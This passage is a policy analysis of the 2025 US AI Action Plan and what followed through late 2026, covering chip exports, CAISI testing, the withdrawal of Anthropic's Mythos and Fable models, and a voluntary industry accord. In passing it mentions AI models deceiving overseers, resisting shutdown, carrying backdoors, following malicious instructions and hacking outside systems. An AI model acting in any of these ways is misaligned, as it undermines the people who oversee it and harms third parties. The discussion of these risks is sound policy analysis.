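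So far the order has mainly produced paperwork. The remaining risk is the agency's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't clearly define. Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF told Will that officials could use it to reject a company over content they simply chose to call ideological.

### Selling the whole stack

Trump's export order rests on the idea that countries will buy AI systems from someone, and that the seller will gain lasting influence. The Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) sets out how the government should help American companies sell first:

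1. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package must include chips and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for a use such as farming or health care.
2. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who would build, own and run the data centres, and lists the federal help it wants. It must also obey the export controls.
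3. Commerce picks the winners after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office.
4. Federal agencies offer the winners support, which can include loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk.

*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, and that officials worried they lacked the staff for the work. On 16 November, almost 16 months after the order, the department named the first 33 groups. It now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

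Salesforce leads one of the groups. Its package combines the company's cloud system and data tools with AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Commerce was due to open a second phase on 30 November for single deals, which do not have to include the full stack.

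The November announcement created a list of sellers but no sale, and the largest deals of Trump's term came about without the programme. In May 2025, two months before the order, he announced huge data centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. These projects support the argument in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) that the government should use the programme for its own strategic ends, not just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A subsidised loan is easiest to justify where the buyer would otherwise choose Huawei. The second phase makes sense for the same reason, since few governments want to buy everything from one group.

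### Tighter controls and sales to China

The plan also calls for tighter export controls. It describes denying advanced computing power to adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". It recommends new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, since existing rules mostly cover complete systems. It also recommends penalties such as tariffs if allies sell what the United States restricts.

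The plan's most novel suggestion is to check where chips are, though it asks officials only to "explore" this. A trusted server can send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The method cannot identify the building a chip is in, but a chip sold to Malaysia and moved to Beijing could not reply fast enough to appear to be near a server in Kuala Lumpur.

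Trump also made it easier for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell to China. In April 2025 his administration had blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, about a week before the plan came out, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, in return for a 25% share. A rule in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

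Supporters say that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software write code that is hard to move to Huawei's chips, and every Chinese order for Nvidia chips leaves Huawei with less money for research. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Opponents answer that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Chips can train models for the Chinese armed forces as well as for shops and banks. As long as factories cannot meet world demand, a chip sold to China may also mean one fewer for American companies.

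The opponents of selling have the stronger argument about China. A buyer can use the computing power at once, whereas dependence takes years to build and works only if the customer accepts it. Beijing has been trying to avoid dependence. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and at first held up imports of the H200, while continuing to support Huawei. The case for selling is much stronger in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which have no equivalent of Huawei to protect.

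Yet Commerce's next restrictions covered both countries. On 16 November 2026, the day it named its 33 export groups, the department began to require new licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert the chips. The same rule is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes from training models on American chips in other people's data centres. Data-centre operators and exporters must now check who owns or controls their customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

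In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. According to Johnson, an associate of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang reportedly helped broker $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. Huang resigned days before the rule came out. The plan had recommended closer monitoring of diverted chips 16 months earlier.

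### How far industry got its way

The tech right did best on the rules for building models, where the plan places almost no requirements on developers. It did less well on copyright. Andreessen Horowitz wanted developers to be free to train on published work, and Trump endorsed the idea in his launch speech, but the plan does not mention it. The plan also omits visas for skilled foreign workers, a cause that had made Krishnan's appointment controversial on the right (Brady, 2026, *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*). In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas of the type technology companies use most. The plan also includes a programme for testing dangerous capabilities, which the tech right had not asked for.

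Later policy moved further from the "little tech" ideal. By June 2026 Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that in September Trump issued an order on "super intelligence" alongside an accord with the industry, and that Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. By November the administration was reportedly preparing to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "national champions", though start-up investors might well prefer neutral rules to a government that favours three large companies.

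Critics on the left called the plan a favour to Big Tech (Edwards, 2025, *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, joined more than 90 organisations in calling for a "People's AI Action Plan" that would put workers and consumers ahead of technology and oil companies. Some of the angriest criticism came from Trump's own side. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, attacked the threat to states' rights and the rush to expand AI with few safeguards. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, accused technology investors of using the White House for their own ends.

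Companies would hardly have asked for some of the plan's export controls or for a political test in federal contracts, so the claim that industry wrote the plan is too simple. The concern about conflicts of interest has more substance. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while shaping policies that affected them. Sacks rejected the report and said the job had cost him money. White House ethics waivers had allowed him to keep working on AI policy while he held some of those investments.

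## The plan's safety measures and how safety advocates judged them

Trump signed orders to carry out the plan's ideas on data centres, exports and "woke AI", but none to carry out its safety measures, which require almost nothing of AI companies. Nevertheless, most safety advocates (people and groups mainly concerned with large-scale harm from advanced AI) were pleased with the safety measures in July 2025.

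### What the plan recommends

According to the plan, even specialists often cannot explain why a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) gave a particular answer. The plan therefore recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. If an intelligence agency used a model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs, for example, interpretability research could show whether the model recognised the launchers or only the tyre tracks around them. Robustness research would make it harder for an enemy to fool the model with a painted pattern, and control research would limit the damage if the model malfunctioned or worked against its users.

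The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology, would lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Several departments would also organise a "hackathon" in which academics look for flaws in AI systems. Companies do not have to take part or use the results.

The plan also calls for a better science of evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how reliably. If a model fails to find a software flaw, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions. NIST, the Energy Department and other science agencies would work on better methods, and NIST would write guidelines for agencies that test their own systems. The plan comes closest to imposing a duty on companies when it suggests that regulators "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law.

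CAISI would test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Government testers can run some checks that companies can't, such as whether a model gives away nuclear secrets, because the tester has to know what the secrets are. But CAISI would work "in partnership" with developers, so it would need their consent, and the plan gives it no power to delay a release. CAISI would also examine foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider change how a system behaves.

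The plan would add AI to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to share warnings about AI threats. Developers would have no new duty to report accidents caused by their models.

The plan's strictest measure would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* lists this first among the plan's biosecurity provisions, along with a call for real enforcement instead of voluntary assurances. The White House science office would also help suppliers share data on suspicious customers, since a buyer rejected by one company can try another. The purchasing requirement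 would bind only grant holders directly. Suppliers that do not screen could lose those customers, but could still sell to privately funded buyers.

### Why safety advocates were relieved

Expectations for the plan had been "rock bottom", according to *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Its author had not expected even lip service to AI's risks. There were good reasons for this pessimism. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and House Republicans had then voted for the moratorium on state AI laws. The plan mentions CAISI 17 times, although CAISI's survival had been in doubt until about six weeks before the plan came out, as staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pointed out.

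Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Transformer that the plan was "cautiously promising". ARI's review, *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, described the interpretability programme as central to the plan and said that many provisions reflected a bipartisan consensus. It also warned that the threat to states' funding and the demand for "objective" models could split both parties. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, described parts of the plan as a "step in the right direction".

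LawAI's Charlie Bullock (2025) was more positive in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, praising the tests for weapons risks and the focus on standards. He also liked the incident planning because it would make the country more resilient without directly burdening developers. Anthropic praised the research on interpretability, control and robustness, according to Blockchain News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster US Leadership*. The company also wanted transparency standards for developers, which the plan lacks, and strict controls on chip exports.

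The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most detailed verdict, going through the plan clause by clause in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He found the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric" and was surprised that the plan included interpretability research. Most of his complaints were that good provisions were too weak to achieve their aims. He also doubted that anyone could have got a much better plan past the people who had to approve it.

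Much of this praise reflects fears of a worse plan. The plan has no reporting duty like the one in Biden's order. The same groups would probably have called the same text a retreat if a president friendlier to regulation had published it in 2024.

### What advocates thought was missing

The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, or the possibility that humans could lose control of such a system. Kleinman called this a "missed opportunity". Research on control helps with the problem whatever the White House calls it, and a plan that used the term "AGI" might never have been approved, but the omission also affects testing. The plan lists dangers that arise mostly when people misuse a model, such as cyberattacks and weapons. It does not call for CAISI to test whether a model would deceive its overseers or resist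 being shut down, a danger that Biden's order had at least named.

Developers also remain free not to test their models. Transformer wrote that an "evaluations ecosystem" is useful only if companies evaluate their models. Defenders of the plan can answer that the leading companies already ran such tests, and that a president's authority to require them is doubtful, as the dispute over Biden's reporting duty showed. The objection is therefore better directed at Congress. Oscar Delaney of IAPS suggested that Congress start by protecting whistleblowers. He argued that the public needs to know more about the models companies use internally, since those may be more advanced than any adversary's.

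The disagreement about the plan's tone is harder to settle. The plan opens by declaring that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it. Mowshowitz objected that this doesn't allow for the possibility of anything going wrong. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS accepted that the United States has good security reasons to want to lead, but thought the focus on China played down a "possible shared competitor", namely powerful AI that no human controls. They suggested that the two countries might agree to keep models reasoning in human language, as many now do before answering, because overseers can read that reasoning and may spot a dangerous intention.

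Bullock, however, told Transformer that the plan had been well received because it recognised that safety and innovation "aren't conflicting values". The race may even have helped get the safety provisions included, since the plan justifies interpretability research largely by the armed forces' need for predictable systems. Still, a company that believes second place is worthless has a strong reason to cut its testing short, and the plan gives it no reason to wait. Whether the provisions would outweigh that pressure depended on how fully the government carried them out.

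### What the government delivered

CAISI made a good start at the end of September 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As Mowshowitz had hoped, CAISI looked beyond the models' loyalty to Communist Party positions. It found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models.

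In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). CAISI already had similar arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The post described these arrangements as a practical checkpoint without legal force, which is close to what the plan had recommended.

Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that CAISI's director resigned in July after three months and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By November the centre was still "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

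The centre's officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Closer ties could give the small centre more influence, but they also make it easier for political staff to pressure its testers. Outsiders cannot check for such pressure if the test results stay private.

IAPS warned in 2025 that CAISI needed funding and a legal basis. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would provide the legal basis and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). After committee approval, a bill must still pass both chambers, and Congress must separately appropriate any money it authorises.

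The plan promised tougher enforcement of DNA screening while researchers were still waiting to learn what the rules would be. Biden's officials had written a screening framework for federally funded buyers, which relied on suppliers to attest that they complied. In May 2025, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. That deadline fell eleven days after the plan came out, and the office missed it.

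The DARPA-led research programme is difficult to hold to account because the plan set no budget or deadline for it. Jenny Marron of IAPS had anticipated this problem. She expected agencies to make trade-offs as budgets and staff shrank across the government, and no executive order backed the security measures.

### Voluntary access and two withdrawn models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the White House began to reconsider its approach. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models:

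1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government secure access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency design the terms of access, in consultation with NIST.

An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

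Reactions split over whether the order did too little or too much. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it could be the basis for a workable system but regretted that Trump had not made it compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad presidential discretion and bypassed normal rulemaking.

Events soon supported Heath's view. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban on foreigners using Fable "chaotic". In practice the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad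 news". In early July the administration approved a wider launch.

Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the 2025 plan, argued when Trump signed the June order that it really set up an involuntary licensing regime. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. Adam Conner made the case at length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that no single step created a licensing system, but that companies could now see what happened to a developer that displeased the government. Conner's think tank leans left and Ball had worked for Trump, so their agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible.

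For a company planning a launch, the situation differs little from licensing. No law requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model, as a licensing law would, but Commerce had shown that it could force a product off the market, and OpenAI held back after only a request.

Safety advocates had long wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, and Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The problem is the administration's secrecy, since it reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that the group Protect Democracy had sued for information about it. Officials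 were still refusing to release any in November.

Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are holding back a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike its maker. This is a current concern with Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Conner also imagined the government naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner", giving it early access to a new model before an election, and refusing the Democrats the same access. He wanted Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

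The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and leaves NIST in a supporting role. It argued that CAISI should lead the evaluations. The 2025 plan had given it that role.

### The September accord

By September 2026 AI companies had disclosed a series of incidents in which their models hacked outside systems. Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), some companies were already taking some of these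 steps or had previously promised to. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the most prominent industry advocate of slowing down, signed it but called it only "a start", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, by contrast, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

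The academics NPR quoted were divided. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California saw a balance between regulation and room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing should be trusted so much after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

The sceptics had new evidence on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might have caught the problem, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. However, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so voluntary restraint sometimes works.

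Trump also signed an order that day telling the government to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The change imposes no safety duty, and it makes the term less useful to safety advocates, who use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. Under the order, the term also covers America.gov, the chatbot Trump had launched that morning to help people find government services.

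Trump also still described AI as a race, saying that day that there would be no "second place". Yet a week earlier the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, a modest version of the cooperation that Guest and O'Brien had recommended. Trump played down the agreement, saying he had not wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead.

In October the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its findings are due around the start of February 2027.
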